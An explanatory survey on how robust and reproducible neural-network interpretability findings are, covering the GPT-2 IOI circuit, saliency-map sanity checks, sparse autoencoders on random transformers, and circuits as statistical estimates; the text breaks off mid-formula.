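# Robustness and reproducibility of neural network interpretability findings

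## What it means to reproduce an interpretability finding

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the computation inside it. Developers choose a network's architecture and training data, but the training process sets the millions or billions of numbers the network computes with. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of explaining a network into three steps: break it into parts, propose what each part does, then test the proposal. The results are claims, such as that a certain neuron responds to dogs, or that about two dozen components together pick out the right name in a sentence. Another team that repeats the work may get the same result, a slightly different one, or none. How concerning a mismatch is depends on what the second team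 kept the same.

### Parts, features and interventions

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a score, its logit; the higher the logit, the more probable the token. In between, every token position carries a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

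$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the input, and the other terms are what the two blocks in each layer, attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron), have added so far. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, but it shows why transformers suit this kind of study. All the terms are added together, so a researcher can ask how much of the total came from a single component.

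Attention blocks consist of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it has access to, and converts the matches into weights. It then writes a transformed, weighted mixture of information from those positions into the current one. The head "attends to" the positions with the most weight. MLP blocks process each position separately. They consist of neurons, each of which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a nonlinear function. A neuron's activation is its output for a given input.

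A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a name having occurred before. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. Researchers therefore often look for features as directions in activation space rather than as individual neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This would explain polysemantic neurons, though Barez and colleagues point out that they can also arise in networks with enough dimensions for every feature.

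A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such directions apart. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as $Dz$, where $D$ is a large dictionary of directions and $z$ a list of coefficients, almost all of them zero. The standard recipe minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

so that the SAE pays for inaccurate copies and also for using many dictionary entries at once, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate. The copies are never perfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a measurement on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, in which swapping the model's activations for SAE reconstructions cost it 10% of its performance when the SAE had trained on task-specific data, and 40% when the SAE had trained on the full distribution of text. An SAE also comes out of a training run of its own, so anybody who relies on one has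 two trained networks to worry about.

A direction may be active on French text without the network using it for anything, so researchers intervene to test whether it is used. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, to see what changes. Activation patching copies a component's activation from the run on one input into the run on another. For example, if copying one attention head's output from a sentence about Anna into a sentence about Mary changes the model's answer, that head carried information that affected the answer. With enough of these experiments, a team can propose a circuit, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour.

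### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this for a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", both a competent reader and GPT-2 small continue with "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling the slots from a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their main metric was the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, which averaged 3.56.

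The following algorithm is enough to do the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The procedure is simple. The interesting claim is that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads implement it, and that these heads fall into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the Mary and John sentence |
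|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal where it stood |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
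| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push down the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Their method, path patching, is activation patching restricted to chosen routes through the network. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, replaced what one head sent along one route with what it would have sent for a sentence containing three unrelated names, and looked for a fall in the logit difference. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, near the end of the network, stood out (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9). A separate check showed that these heads copy names in general. When the team simulated one of them attending fully to a name, that name was among its top five outputs more than 95%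 of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for the heads that influence these three, the heads that influence those, and so on back through the layers.

Some of what turned up is less obvious than the algorithm. The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name occurred twice and where it first stood, and the position counts for more. Wang and colleagues reversed or scrambled the two signals separately and found that the logit difference comes to roughly

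$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is scrambled. So the model relies mostly on a pointer ("ignore whoever stands there") and only secondarily on the name itself.

They also proposed three tests of whether a circuit is a good explanation. The faithfulness test compares the full model's average logit difference, $F(M)$, with that of the circuit alone, $F(C)$, measured with every head outside the circuit ablated. A faithful circuit has a small gap between the two. Here $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

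A circuit $C$ is complete if it and the full model $M$ still perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For any set $K$ of heads from the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small; a large gap means that the circuit omits parts of the model that help with the task. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but when they searched greedily for the most damaging set, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). By this test the circuit is badly incomplete, and the sets that show this mix heads from several classes in ways the team could not interpret.

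Minimality requires that removing each head changes the logit difference in at least one state of the circuit, where other heads may already have been removed. All 26 heads meet this criterion, but for some of them the change is as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

A comparison in the same paper shows that faithfulness proves little on its own. Wang and colleagues built a naïve 13-head circuit by leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and three heads with blurry attention patterns. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, smaller than that of the full 26-head circuit. Removing random heads or whole classes of heads shows that the naïve circuit is incomplete. The full circuit passes those tests, but the two do about equally badly under the greedy search. Both also leave the MLP blocks running as normal, and the model cannot do the task at all once every MLP after the first is removed.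 The IOI paper therefore gives a good partial account of the attention heads, on one family of sentences, in one set of weights.

### Five things people mean by "does it reproduce?"

Reproducibility, in the strict sense, means getting the same result from the same code, data and settings. Replication means getting the same finding from new data, a new analysis or a newly trained network. Robustness is how little a finding changes when researchers vary something that should not matter. In conversation, people use these terms interchangeably, and "does it reproduce?" can refer to any of five checks.

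| What the second team does | The IOI version |
|---|---|
| Reruns the same code on the same data | Run the original scripts again and see whether the faithfulness gap is still 0.46 |
| Draws a new sample of inputs | Look for the circuit with other names in the templates, or with other wordings |
| Changes the settings of the analysis | Ablate heads to zero instead of to an average |
| Retrains the network or the measuring tool | Train GPT-2 small again from another seed and search it for name movers |
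| Turns to a different model | Look for the same three steps in GPT-2 medium |

(A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training or analysis, such as the initial weights or the sample drawn.)

An example from outside IOI suggests that rerunning the same code is more than a formality. An activation patch is evidence about a network's normal workings only if the network could plausibly have reached the patched state by itself. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tried to detect patches that fail this condition. They planted extra pathways in GPT-2 small and three larger models. These pathways are inactive on every ordinary prompt in the study but can activate when an intervention puts the network into an unusual state, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which interventions had produced the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. They then scored several detectors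 by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Liu and Chen ran one GPT-2 configuration, on a task of choosing between "he" and "she", on two graphics processors, a consumer card and a data-centre H20, with the same code, settings and seed. Among the successful interventions, the score of a detector from earlier work fell from 0.72 on the consumer card to 0.51 on the H20, or from moderately useful to useless. One of Liu and Chen's own detectors fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The number of wrong-route successes, which the detectors were meant to find, also fell, from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853.

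Liu and Chen attribute this to a matrix decomposition and an optimiser that searches for the best direction to intervene on, both of which gave different results on the two machines. Presumably, tiny rounding differences are enough to lead the optimiser to a different direction. The figure of 0.21 shouldn't be treated as a typical error bar, because it comes from one configuration and the second machine had far fewer bad cases to score. Liu and Chen's detectors scored 0.99 or better on both machines on the broader question of whether a planted pathway supplied more than half of the decision, across successful and failed interventions alike. Still, a table from either machine alone, printed to two decimal places, would have looked reliable. Liu and Chen's remedy is to report results only as averages over many configurations.

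*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator that checks interpretability studies carried out by AI agents, partly by rerunning them. Code that would not run was a common problem, and in one case some of the scripts behind the reported experiments were missing. In a study of how a model predicts acronyms, the rerun recovered an overlapping circuit, but a correlation that measures the circuit's quality was 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66. The discrepancy appeared in all three of the evaluator's runs, so a fault in the original study's evaluation is a more likely explanation than chance.

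What a test on new inputs shows depends on how new they are. New names in the old templates test whether the finding depended on the particular names sampled, while new wordings test whether it applies to indirect objects outside those 15 templates. Wang and colleagues tried passages that repeat both names. They added a sentence about Mary having a good day between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that "Mary" also occurs twice before the model has to answer. If the model works by discarding repeated names, this should confuse it. The model favoured the wrong name 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary sentences and 0.4% in a control where the extra sentence repeated the subject instead. Errors increased as the circuit predicts, which is modest evidence for it. Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit, and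 their S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their explanation doesn't cover. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) later evaluated the circuit on further variants of the prompt, some with several mentions of the indirect object, and notes that little earlier work had tested any circuit outside the prompt format that produced it.

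Settings are easy to overlook because most of them appear in a methods section and look technical. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads with averages instead of zeros, because zeros gave noisy results. They took the averages over sentences with three different names. One name always occurs twice in ordinary IOI sentences, so averaging over those would have kept the repetition they wanted to remove. They also used a 2% cut-off to select backup heads. They describe the cut-off as arbitrary but add that the exact choice of these heads hardly affects the circuit's performance. These decisions are all defensible, but another careful team could have made different ones.

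A more drastic change is to swap the unit of analysis. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reanalyzed the IOI task using SAE features instead of whole attention heads, and reports strong consistency with the original circuit from Wang and colleagues. The roles match, with features for moving names, inhibition, induction and previous tokens. However, only seven of the ten heads that the paper matches to these features are in the original circuit (an eighth, 4.1, may be a misprint for 4.11). Whether this is the same finding depends on whether the original finding was about roles or particular heads, which published claims about circuits do not always make clear.

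Before training, the heads within a layer are interchangeable, so head 9.6 in a retrained GPT-2 small need not correspond to head 9.6 in the original. A comparison between the two models therefore has to match heads by what they do. Few people have made such comparisons. *Position* (2026) argues that a science of AI must study how networks develop in training, and it criticizes most circuit analysis for looking at a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Researchers typically don't know whether a circuit in GPT-2 small would exist under a different seed or was already there halfway through training. The paper cites work by Rivière and Trott on how models tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word, in which the layers holding the most important heads varied from seed to seed.

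In a first look at the IOI task in a different model, GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that a small set of heads again drives the output directly, but that some of these heads do not attend to the names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) then reproduced the circuit in that model. The basic algorithm is the same: some heads detect the duplicate name, others write an inhibitory signal, and mover heads copy the remaining name. However, GPT-2 medium has only one active negative mover head, 19.1, which attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's score. It therefore favors the right answer, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small work against it.

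### Failing a test and still being true

Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which separately trained networks learn similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which they also develop similar internal representations. They judge the weak form better supported. The GPT-2 medium result is consistent with this view, since an algorithm carries over but a component does not.

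A circuit can therefore be real in one model and absent in another. The claim that GPT-2 small completes these sentences using these 26 heads is about one particular set of weights. Suppose someone retrains GPT-2 small and the new network does IOI with a different arrangement of heads, or with a method that doesn't involve duplicate names. The claim, if it was true of the old weights, is still true of them, but the wider claim that language models in general, or even GPT-2s in general, solve the task this way is false. Wang and colleagues compare their study to work on model organisms in biology, where a finding in one species is often useful for understanding others. It is reasonable to hope that circuits carry over in the same way, but results from one model can't establish that they do.

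Incompatible circuits from two analyses of the same weights on the same sentences are harder to excuse than a failure to reproduce a finding in a second network, because differences between networks can't explain them. At least one of the analyses is wrong, or each has found only part of the mechanism. A failure on new inputs falls between these two cases. It may only narrow the claim to the sentences that the team tested, which matters if the claim was about indirect objects in general but not if it was about 15 templates.

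Passing can be just as uninformative, because a script with a mistake in it will repeat the mistake on every machine. The naïve 13-head circuit would presumably show a faithfulness gap of about 0.1 in every measurement and still omit the backup heads.

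## Explanations tested with input noise and randomised networks

Before researchers looked for circuits in language models, much interpretability work studied image classifiers. It usually produced feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input mattered to the output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, in which the pixels that mattered most are brightest. Researchers have no known correct maps to compare these with, so they test them by changing the image or the network and seeing how the map changes. One test adds a little noise to the image, which should leave the map roughly the same. Another replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random, which should change the map a great deal.

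### Noise that leaves the label alone

The simplest attribution is the gradient. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for the class it predicts, the attribution of pixel $i$ is $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $\bar{x}$ (often all black) to the actual image, and multiplies by the distance between them:

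$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

DeepLIFT also uses a reference image, but it passes credit back through the layers based on how much each neuron's activation differs from its activation on that image.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested all three methods on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that the small classifier SqueezeNet classified correctly. They first moved every pixel value up or down at random by a fixed amount. With a step of 8 (presumably on the usual 0 to 255 scale), the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average for every method.

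They then searched for noise that would change the map more. Their attack takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the difference between the old map and the new one, and keeps only images that still get the original label. One version moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Another concentrates the importance in a region the attacker chooses. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the bright part of the map to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. Integrated gradients resisted these attacks better than the other methods, but still poorly.

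The 30% figure is less bad than it sounds, because an image of this size has roughly 50,000 pixels and two random choices of 1,000 would share only about 2% of their pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues report in an appendix that random noise changed local pockets of the maps but did not substantially alter their overall shape. The maps can therefore still show whether the network used the bird or the branch, but they are unreliable for reading off individual pixels. Targeted attacks are more serious because they move the whole shape.

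### Is the explanation fragile, or the network?

A network can compute the function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ exactly as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, where ReLU is an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. At the input (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and depends only on $x_1$. If the input changes to (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00 but now depends only on $x_2$.

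| Attribution to $(x_1, x_2)$ | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Gradient averaged over random noise (standard deviation 0.1) | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |

Changing each input by 0.01 moves the entire attribution from one input to the other. Integrated gradients have the same problem, because the larger input stays larger along the whole line from zero. Under the noise test, both explanations are as fragile as possible.

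They are also correct, because a small change to $x_2$ has no effect at the first point and a small change to $x_1$ has no effect at the second. If a function bends sharply, a faithful account of its local behaviour has to change abruptly at the bend, and an account that stayed the same would be wrong on at least one side. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves say that the saliency map correctly captures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that the maps differ because the network is fragile. SmoothGrad, the averaged gradient in the last row, hardly changes because it describes a neighbourhood rather than a point. As a result, it gives $x_2$ nearly half the credit at a point where small changes to $x_2$ have no effect.

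Their mathematics fits this reading. For a small change $\delta$ to the input of a smooth function, the gradient changes by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the function bends. A linear model has $H = 0$ and its gradient never moves. For the slightly richer model $f = g(w^\top x)$, with $g$ a curved function, each attribution changes in relative terms by

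$$\frac{w^\top \delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can maximise $w^\top\delta$ by matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, which gives $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. If the $d$ weights are equal in size and $w$ has length 1, $\sum_i |w_i|$ is $\sqrt{d}$, or nearly 390 for an image of 150,000 numbers. Each change is too small to see, but all of them increase $w^\top\delta$. The remedies Ghorbani and colleagues propose include limiting how nonlinear the network can be during training, which changes the network rather than the method that produces the map. *FAR* (2020) later presented methods that make maps more stable under such attacks, as measured by the overlap of the top 300 pixels.

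Whether the jump matters depends on how the explanation is used. A doctor who asks which part of a scan led to a diagnosis expects nearly the same answer for nearly identical scans, and a gradient that is exact at one point doesn't guarantee that. An explanation that passes the noise test carries over to neighbouring inputs, but passing isn't evidence that the explanation is right, since a map that always highlights the centre of the image would pass perfectly. If an explanation fails, either the network or the method is unstable, and a researcher has to examine the function the network computes to find out which.

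### A shift that changes nothing

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, constructed a case in which the network can't take the blame. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0. This required no training. If $m$ is the constant added to every image, each first-layer neuron can cancel it by changing its bias $b$:

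$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

The two networks share all their weights and give the same output for every digit, with 98.3% accuracy, and their gradients are identical too.

Some attributions still change, including those from a common method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel value. This method always gives a black pixel coded as 0 a score of zero, but it gives the same pixel coded as −1 a score of minus its gradient, so the empty background appears important. Integrated gradients stay the same if the baseline is the darkest value in the data, but they change if it is a vector of zeros, because zero means black in the first coding and white in the second. A researcher who leaves the baseline at zero therefore switches from comparing the digit with a black image to comparing it with a white one, probably without noticing.

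Using the darkest value as the baseline doesn't make integrated gradients reliable in general. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered box to every image instead of a constant, and adjusted the biases to match, the box appeared in integrated-gradients maps for every baseline they tried. PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from how the data vary, was the only attribution method in that comparison that the shift didn't affect. Kindermans and colleagues also built a shift from a hand-drawn cat to make a chosen picture appear in the product of gradient and input.

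Failing this test is more damaging than failing the noise test, because the maps differ due to the choice of baseline, which is a convention, rather than curvature in the function. Each map may still be correct relative to its own baseline, but a published map is incomplete if it doesn't state that baseline. Circuit researchers make the same kind of choice when they ablate a head and pick a value to replace its output, such as its value on a noised input.

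### Maps of an untrained network

An explanation of what a network learned should change when random weights replace the learned ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages from the output layer down to the input, and computed saliency maps at each stage. They did the same with smaller networks on MNIST and on a set of clothing images.

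Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, as they should. So did maps from GradCAM, which weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their gradients to show which regions mattered. Maps from Guided BackProp, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, did not change even when no trained weights were left. Neither did maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided BackProp. Both guided methods were popular, partly because their maps look crisp.

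In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights. They trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could not have learned a real relation between image and label, and they did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp maps did change somewhat, but they still gave positive importance to most of the digit, and a reader could easily have mistaken them for maps of a working classifier.

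Integrated gradients fell in between, depending on how the maps are compared. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The rank correlation between the old and new maps also stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so much of the visible structure in the map comes from the photograph.

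A random network can produce a sensible-looking map because its gradients can still pick out edges in the image. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a small example in which one 3×3 filter slides over the image, each result goes through a ReLU, and the network adds up the outputs. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. These units are all active or all inactive in a uniform region, but the pattern changes at an edge, so edges stand out in the map whatever the filter's weights are. Edges also tend to lie on the object in the picture, which makes the map look like an explanation. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar images.

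Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task confounds this result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network that responds to the digit at all will give a map of the digit. That is also the correct map for a trained network, so the two maps agree even when the method has no fault. In causal terms, the task influences both which network researchers train and which images they test it on, so a fair comparison has to consider different tasks.

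They therefore built tasks for which a correct map can't highlight the whole object. In one task, each image shows two pictures side by side, one from each of two groups of classes (an espresso and a baboon, for example), and the network has to name only the one from the first group. Once the network was trained to about 77% accuracy, both the plain gradient and Guided BackProp highlighted only the espresso. With the random network and one without the extra training, the maps covered both pictures. Guided BackProp therefore passed this test, and the plain gradient passed on every task of this kind.

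This refutes the claim that Guided BackProp is independent of the network in general. The method is still unsafe on ordinary photographs, where a user would get much the same map from a network that had learned nothing. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mostly example maps that readers must compare by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against, although the difference between espresso and baboon is hard to misread. Yona and Greenfeld still hold that an explanation of a network must depend on the network. More worryingly, they conclude that the test, done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it cannot tell good methods from bad ones.

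Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to its own saliency maps, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomising the weights, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test does not support that conclusion, because a low correlation shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and a method could depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

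### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, brought the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders. They worked with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
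- a model whose weights are all random, but with the same mean and variance in each weight matrix as the trained ones;
- the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token on entry) and the matrix that turns the final vector into scores;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

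An SAE has too many dictionary entries, or latents, for people to examine, so researchers have a language model read text on which a latent is active and describe the latent briefly. To score these descriptions, Heap and colleagues mostly gave a language model passages with certain tokens marked and asked it to judge, from the description alone, whether the latent was active on those tokens. They scored 100 latents per SAE by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

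In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. Measures of how accurately the SAE copies the activations were also often similar. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues (2023), who could use automatic scores to tell a trained one-layer transformer from one with random weights. The result therefore applies to average scores in larger models, not to every SAE.

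How could a network that has learned nothing have interpretable features? One of the explanations that Heap and colleagues offer is that it inherits them from the text. Suppose the input to a layer already has the form that an SAE looks for, $x = Dz$ with $z$ mostly zeros. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which has the same sparse coefficients with a different dictionary. A random layer thus passes the structure on, and in toy experiments a small random network even seemed to make its inputs sparser. Words are sparse to begin with, since any given word is absent from most positions. The control fits this account, because it removes the link between a word and its vector, and the scores collapse.

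The usual reply to the paper is that the scoring method explains a good part of the similarity. Latents that are active on a single token are the easiest to describe. "Active on the word *file*" is a complete description, and any competent judge will score well with it. A random transformer has many such latents, so it can get a high average score without containing anything more abstract. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that many latents from a random-weight version of their one-layer model were single-token ones, and that most of the others made no sense to them.

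Data from Heap and colleagues support the reply. For each latent, they took the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$, and computed the entropy $-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$, which is zero when the latent is active on only one token and grows as its activity spreads. In trained models the entropy rises from layer to layer. In random models it tends to be lower and does not rise with depth. So a difference between trained and random transformers shows up in SAE latents but is not reflected in the average score. They call their entropy measure preliminary, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models beyond what is in random ones. They also cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, where SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

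An SAE whose scores match those from a random transformer may still have found something true. The random model really does keep track of which token is present. What the match rules out is using the score as evidence that training put the feature there. If the trained model scores clearly higher, learning has made some difference to the features, but the network may still make no use of any particular one, which only an intervention can establish. (SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds also differ from one another, which is a separate problem.)

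### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues randomised the network under study, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network unchanged and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE's encoder decides which latents are active, and its decoder is the dictionary of directions. In one baseline they fixed the decoder at random directions and trained the rest, and in another they fixed the encoder instead. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, they let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

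They compared these with ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, and on Llama-3-8B. Besides reconstruction, they measured sparse probing (how well the best single latent predicts a concept such as the sentiment of a review; 0.5 is chance) and causal editing. In a causal edit, the researcher swaps some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its residents speaking French. The results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three seeds, were:

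| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic interpretability scores were close as well, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and the best baseline differs between measures. The random decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing but does badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. The random decoder in the table also contains some information about the network, because its directions follow the covariance of real activations. Across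 all the models and layers in their appendix, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three seeds.

A "soft-frozen" decoder can also learn more than its name implies. A direction with cosine similarity 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the starting one, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder can align with real features of the model much more closely than chance. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which still permits a similarity of about 0.31, editing fell only to 0.681 and probing to 0.637.

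Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dispute because they knew the true features. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on the result. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Recovery may be better or worse on real activations, but good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has learned the right dictionary.

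### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis tested thousands of small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests, so a few appeared to respond by chance. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. Attribution, probing, SAEs and even causal methods can all yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which should come with a measure of uncertainty and outperform explicit alternatives.

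The parallel is almost exact for sparse probing, which selects the latents that best match a concept. Korznikov and colleagues' Gemma SAEs have 73,728 latents. If each had a one in a thousand chance of tracking the concept by accident, about 74 would. The best accidental match improves as the dictionary grows, which is how a decoder of random directions can score within 0.03 of a trained one.

The analogy is looser in other cases. A dead salmon has no thoughts about people, so any finding that it does is false. But a random transformer does perform a simple computation, and Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE may describe it faithfully. The same goes for the random image network whose maps show edges, since its architecture does make it sensitive to them. A random network is the right comparison for testing whether a network *learned* something, but not whether it *uses* a feature, because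 a feature that comes from the architecture or the data can still affect the trained model's output.

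## Circuits as estimates from a finite sample

A circuit, like an opinion poll, is an estimate from a sample. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit come from experiments on particular sentences, and other sentences might have given a slightly different list. Polls come with a margin of error, but researchers rarely publish one for a circuit. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured that margin for a popular family of automated methods for finding circuits.

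### From one edge to a circuit

These methods look for edges. An edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. To measure what an edge does, a researcher needs a pair of inputs: a clean one, $x$, such as "Then, Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to", and a corrupted one, $x'$, with another name in place of the second "Lisa". The researcher runs the network on $x$ but gives edge $e$ the value it has on $x'$. If $M$ is the task metric (the logit difference, for IOI), the effect of the edge on this pair is

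$$s_e(x, x') = M(x) - M(x \text{ with } e \text{ patched from } x')$$

A claim about the task concerns the mean effect over all such pairs, $S_e = \mathbb{E}[s_e(x, x')]$. Nobody can try every pair, so researchers average over the $n$ pairs they have:

$$\hat{S}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_e(x_i, x'_i)$$

A cut-off on these averages then determines which edges are in the circuit. Méloux and colleagues start with the 30 edges whose averages are largest in absolute value and add more, up to 2,000, until the edges form a path from input to output. A slightly different sample changes each average only slightly, but that can be enough to add or remove an edge near the cut-off.

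Exact effects are expensive, because each edge needs its own run of the network. For 100 pairs, that is more than three million runs of GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates them with a gradient. If the edge carries activation $a$ on the clean input and $a'$ on the corrupted one, then

$$s_e \approx (a - a') \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

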